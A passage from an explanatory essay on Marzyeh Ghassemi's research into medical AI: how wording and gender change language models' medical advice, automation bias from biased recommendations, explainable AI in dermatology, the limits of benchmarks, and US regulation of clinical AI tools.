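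Gourabathina and colleagues note that the method depends on correct labels. If a doctor missed a patient's illness and the model detected it, the method would count the model's correct answer as a mistake and try to correct it. The method also cannot recover information that the original model never learned to represent. Because MIMIC-IV and CheXpert each come from a single institution, neither result shows that the gain would hold at another hospital.

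### When patients write differently

Language models can face distribution shift even within a single hospital, because patients describe the same symptoms in different ways. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, including Ghassemi as last author, tested whether such differences change the models' medical advice. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They excluded cases involving conditions specific to one sex.

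The team altered each text in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or "colourful" (more dramatic), added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and put the text entirely in lower case or capitals. Four models answered the questions: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The team extracted three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should get a resource such as a test.

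Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the team asked the original questions repeatedly and counted only the changes beyond that normal variation. Every alteration made the advice on home management less stable, by 5.4 percentage points for capital letters and up to 12.9 for colourful language. With colourful language, models also wrongly told patients to stay at home 5.9 percentage points more often. Overall accuracy did not change, so an audit that reported only accuracy would have missed this shift towards too little care.

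Under most alterations, the models' advice on whether to see a clinician changed more often for women than for men. The models also wrongly told women not to go more often than they did men. With extra spaces in the text, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women. Similar gaps appeared when the team removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender that each model guessed.

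In a separate test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions. They worked from either a written summary or a simulated conversation. Each of the seven alterations in this test reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Ghassemi said in MIT's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that the work "is strong evidence that models must be audited before use in health care".

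The design has weaknesses. The smaller Llama 3 model, one of the four tested, also rewrote the texts for gender and tone and extracted the decisions from every answer. Doctors' judgements were available for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions. Changing a patient's gender can be medically relevant even for conditions that affect both sexes, because many are more common in one. That objection doesn't apply to typos and extra spaces, which also changed the advice.

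The 2025 study also did not show whether doctors would have reacted to the same changes. The group began to collect that evidence in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which gave altered cases to clinicians as well as models. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity*, with 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and 226,191 responses from five models. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). With colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

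To check that the rewriting had not changed the medical facts, the team looked only at cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B still lost about 3.5 points of accuracy on average, and Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 13 and 14. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the team had selected cases in which they were consistent.

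This time, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. In the 2025 study, altered wording had led to too little care. The two studies used different models and different sets of cases, so the reversal has no single obvious cause. It is consistent with the 2025 paper, which claimed only that advice changes with wording, not that it reliably changes in one direction.

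None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tests newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it compares question formats, not typos, tone or gender. Five models together chose the right level of urgency 70.1% of the time when the questions were in a natural style and 63.6% when the format was constrained, so some of the failures in such tests may come from the format. This is less of a concern for the 2025 wording study, which let the models answer patients freely, but the newer models' scores still depended on how the question was asked.

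## How people use medical AI, and what Ghassemi wants tested and regulated

Testing only a model's answers leaves out how doctors and patients respond to them. They can reject a model's bad advice, but they often follow it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Ghassemi and her colleagues have studied this bias in two large experiments.

### Giving orders and flagging risks

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, with Ghassemi as last author, tested whether biased advice leads people to make biased decisions. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The team told them to call the police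 only if the man might turn violent. The summaries randomly varied in whether they described the man as white or African-American, and whether they identified him as Muslim.

One group of participants had no AI advice. The others had advice from a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The team needed only 2,000 short example sentences to make the biased version suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag for risk of violence, or no flag where the model would have recommended medical help.

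The table gives the odds of a police call for African-American men relative to white men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.54 means the odds were 54% higher.

| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
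| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant differences, and clinical experience gave no clear protection against them.

Flags did less harm than recommendations because they influenced clinicians less. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.8, while a biased flag had no significant effect. Flags from an unbiased model also had less influence, multiplying the odds by only 1.6, compared with 2.7 for recommendations. A hospital that switches to flags therefore gains protection against a biased model but loses some of the benefit of an unbiased one.

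Adam and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have had biases the experiment did not reveal. The summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have put participants on their guard, whereas a name or an accent might not have.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued against relying on explanations of a model's conclusions as a safeguard. A heat map, for instance, highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction. It may show that a patch of lung mattered, but not whether the model detected pneumonia there or reacted to something irrelevant, such as the texture of the image. Doctors have to guess the reason, and they may assume the prediction was based on what they would have looked for. Ghassemi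 and her colleagues wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation instead, although they accepted that explanations can help developers find faults.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect users. Ghassemi was again the last author, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about exactly ten of each person's photographs.

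Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. With AI help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of the gain came from recognising harmless moles, so the AI mainly prevented false alarms rather than missed cancers.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to lay people's accuracy or took away from it.

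| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result, but only because the AI was right five times out of six. If it had been right half the time and people had reacted in the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and bare predictions would have lowered it by 3. A persuasive explanation would therefore do the most harm to patients whom a model serves badly. Ghassemi made a similar point in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), saying that non-experts did better because they relied more on the models, and that the team had simply managed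 to train very good ones for this task.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI help added 21.5 percentage points on average, with a gain of 25.8 points from a bare prediction and 17.7 from one with a written explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the bare prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268).

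Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The result supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because the physicians were right so rarely that they had little accuracy to lose, and any who swapped their own wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong one would have scored the same.

The team also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were more often "deferential" than the physicians. This supports the idea that expertise helps, but the label covers anyone who was never right when the AI was wrong, including people who would have misdiagnosed those few cases without any advice. The same problem affects the finding that the people who did worst on their own deferred most.

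Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Showing the AI's answer first did not significantly change final accuracy in either experiment, but it raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points among those who saw written explanations. In the abstract of the published version, included in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they write only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

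The first experiment supports the 2021 argument, because lay people trusted even written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. The evidence from doctors is more mixed, because written explanations did not improve their accuracy over a bare prediction but did help them judge how sure to be. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI.

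Specialists may also benefit more from explanations than general doctors do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with plain AI and 82.7% accurate with explanations. Of these, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Explanations can therefore help some experts, but they may not expose a model's mistakes.

### Why a high test score is not enough

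If a model's effect depends on its users, testing the model alone cannot show whether a hospital should adopt it. In *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), with Ghassemi as last author, make this argument about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. They point out that many systems with high scores have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They recommend using benchmarks only to find promising candidates, and justifying deployment with evidence such as prospective studies, which follow what happens when people use a system on new patients. They also call for policies that reward developers for this kind of evaluation.

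The two parts of that evidence support different conclusions. If systems with modest scores can help patients, a hospital that uses benchmarks to choose candidates may discard some useful ones. Benchmarks would still be an easy way to reject models that lack basic medical knowledge, but hospitals should not use small differences near the top of a ranking to decide which model gets a trial.

Few evaluations come close to the paper's standard. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* (2025) cites a review in which only 5% of studies evaluating medical language models used real patient data.

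Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, agree that benchmarks are insufficient but attribute this to unstated assumptions about how people will use a model. They distinguish two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the question and how many turns the exchange takes, and better benchmarks can correct them. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, and testing them requires studies of real behaviour.

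Their main example is a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The models identified the condition in 95% of cases when they received complete information in a single prompt. People using the same models managed only 34%, no better than people without them. Raman and colleagues divide the loss as follows:

- Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients wrote the questions instead of doctors.
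- It fell to 64% when the exchange became a conversation with several turns.
- It fell to 34% when people made the final decision themselves.

Better benchmarks could therefore have revealed about half of the loss, 31 of the 61 points. Raman and colleagues caution that the split may not hold elsewhere, and that the size of each step depends on the order in which the assumptions are changed. The last 30 points are the loss left over after the earlier steps, so they may include causes that nobody measured.

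Raman and colleagues propose a "BenchmarkCard", a form on which a benchmark's designers state its assumptions so that a hospital can check them against its own plans. Testing would then proceed in stages, from benchmarks to studies of behaviour. In practice, they disagree only slightly with Zhang, Jeong and colleagues. Both groups want studies with real users before deployment, but Raman and colleagues expect more from improving the benchmarks first. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) are even more hopeful about benchmarks. In *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, they argue that researchers can check empirically whether a benchmark measures the clinical ability it is meant to measure.

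Even a test on a hospital's own patients can give misleading results. In *Why Health AI Implementations Fail*, Karandeep Singh (2024) described a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's analysts calculated an AUC of 0.63, while the vendor calculated 0.88 from the same hospital's data. Singh later co-wrote *Avoiding Common Failures in AI for Health and Medicine* with Ghassemi, Olawale Salaudeen, Haoran Zhang and Eileen Kim, which Healthy ML announced in September 2026 as a publication in *Cell*.

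A change of hospital cannot explain that difference, but the choice of which predictions to count can have a large effect. The analysts' own figure rose to 0.80 when they included predictions made up to three hours after sepsis began. By then doctors may already have suspected sepsis and started treatment, so a correct prediction is much less useful. A regulator that asks for external validation therefore also has to specify when predictions must be made.

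### Her proposals and US rules

Ghassemi's proposals for oversight follow from this research. In the crisis-hotline study, she and her co-authors call for internal and external validation before anyone uses a decision-support model in medicine, and for continual audits of deployed models for errors and bias. They also want developers to test different ways of presenting the advice. The chest X-ray findings support reporting errors by subgroup before approval, and monitoring should continue afterwards because fairness did not carry over between hospitals.

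In a 2024 commentary in *NEJM AI*, Ghassemi and her co-authors argued that regulators should oversee clinical risk scores as well as AI. Many of these scores are simple formulas. The one for vaginal birth after a caesarean, for example, used no machine learning but still treated women differently by race. If audits covered only AI, a hospital could avoid them by using a simpler formula with the same fault.

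US rules meet only some of these demands. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The process usually does not require a new clinical trial. Borfitz (2026), in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, reports that many models in devices used for patient care have never been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

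The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from FDA review if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law thus treats explanations as a safeguard, but Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam thought explanations could not serve as one.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports are unlikely to reveal that a model misses more disease in one group, because each missed case looks like an isolated mistake unless someone compares error rates between groups.

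A federal anti-discrimination rule from 2024 came closer to what Ghassemi wants. It required health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It covered simple scores as well as AI, but it set no maximum fairness gap and prescribed no test. The duty to identify tools depended on their inputs, and a chest X-ray model that receives only an image has no input for race, even though its internal representation may reveal the patient's race.

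### Cost, delay and the comparison with human care

Subgroup testing can require large studies, especially for rare conditions. If a model misses 20% of ill patients, a hospital needs about 250 ill patients per subgroup to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital must follow more than 12,000 people in every subgroup, and testing combinations such as young Black women would require still more people. Small hospitals could not do this alone. Using benchmarks to discard weak models, as Zhang, Jeong and colleagues suggest, would reduce the number of large studies but not the size of each one.

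Delaying a tool that works also harms patients. In *Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025), Ziad Obermeyer told the US House of Representatives that AI can improve the quality of care while reducing its cost, and gave examples from heart attacks to cancer screening. He also led the study that exposed bias in the care-management model that used cost as a proxy for need.

A related objection is that critics should compare AI with the care patients receive now, not with perfect care. Ghassemi's own skin study partly supports this. Without AI, lay people were 3.2 percentage points less accurate for one skin-tone group than for the other, and AI help cut the gap to 1.7 points. The physicians' gap also shrank, from about 4.6 points to 2.9, but it was not statistically significant with or without AI.

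However, the developers had trained the model used by lay people to perform equally well across skin tones. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed physicians' performance gap across skin tones, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. The comparison between AI and human care is therefore a reason to test both.

Ghassemi told Zewe that good AI systems "can improve performance in some health settings", but that developers must weigh this against the errors that deference to AI causes. This addresses the comparison with human care better than the objection about delays from testing. To answer that objection, a regulator would need to estimate how many patients a useful tool would help during the months that a study takes.

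### Testing a tool for pregnancy complications

In December 2026, her group published a pregnancy study with Kaiser Permanente that shows how she approaches a tool she hopes will be useful. The team wanted to forecast seven problems before they began, including pre-eclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure), gestational diabetes, preterm birth and stillbirth. According to McCormick, many earlier studies had identified complications that had already begun. A model that does this can score well but gives doctors no time to prevent the complications.

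The researchers used information that clinics already collect, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, along with patients' education and social circumstances. They wanted to learn which predictions a hospital could use immediately and which would need new measurements. Cassandra Parent, the first author, told McCormick that predicting gestational diabetes, pre-eclampsia and gestational hypertension could have clinical impact and still be "economically viable".

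The group followed part of its own advice by testing the models on the separate All of Us data. The models also use race and ethnicity as inputs, so they need the same scrutiny as the older childbirth score. By the standard of Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, tests on past records qualify these models for a prospective study. That study would have to test whether doctors act on the warnings, and whether mothers and babies in every subgroup do better as a result.
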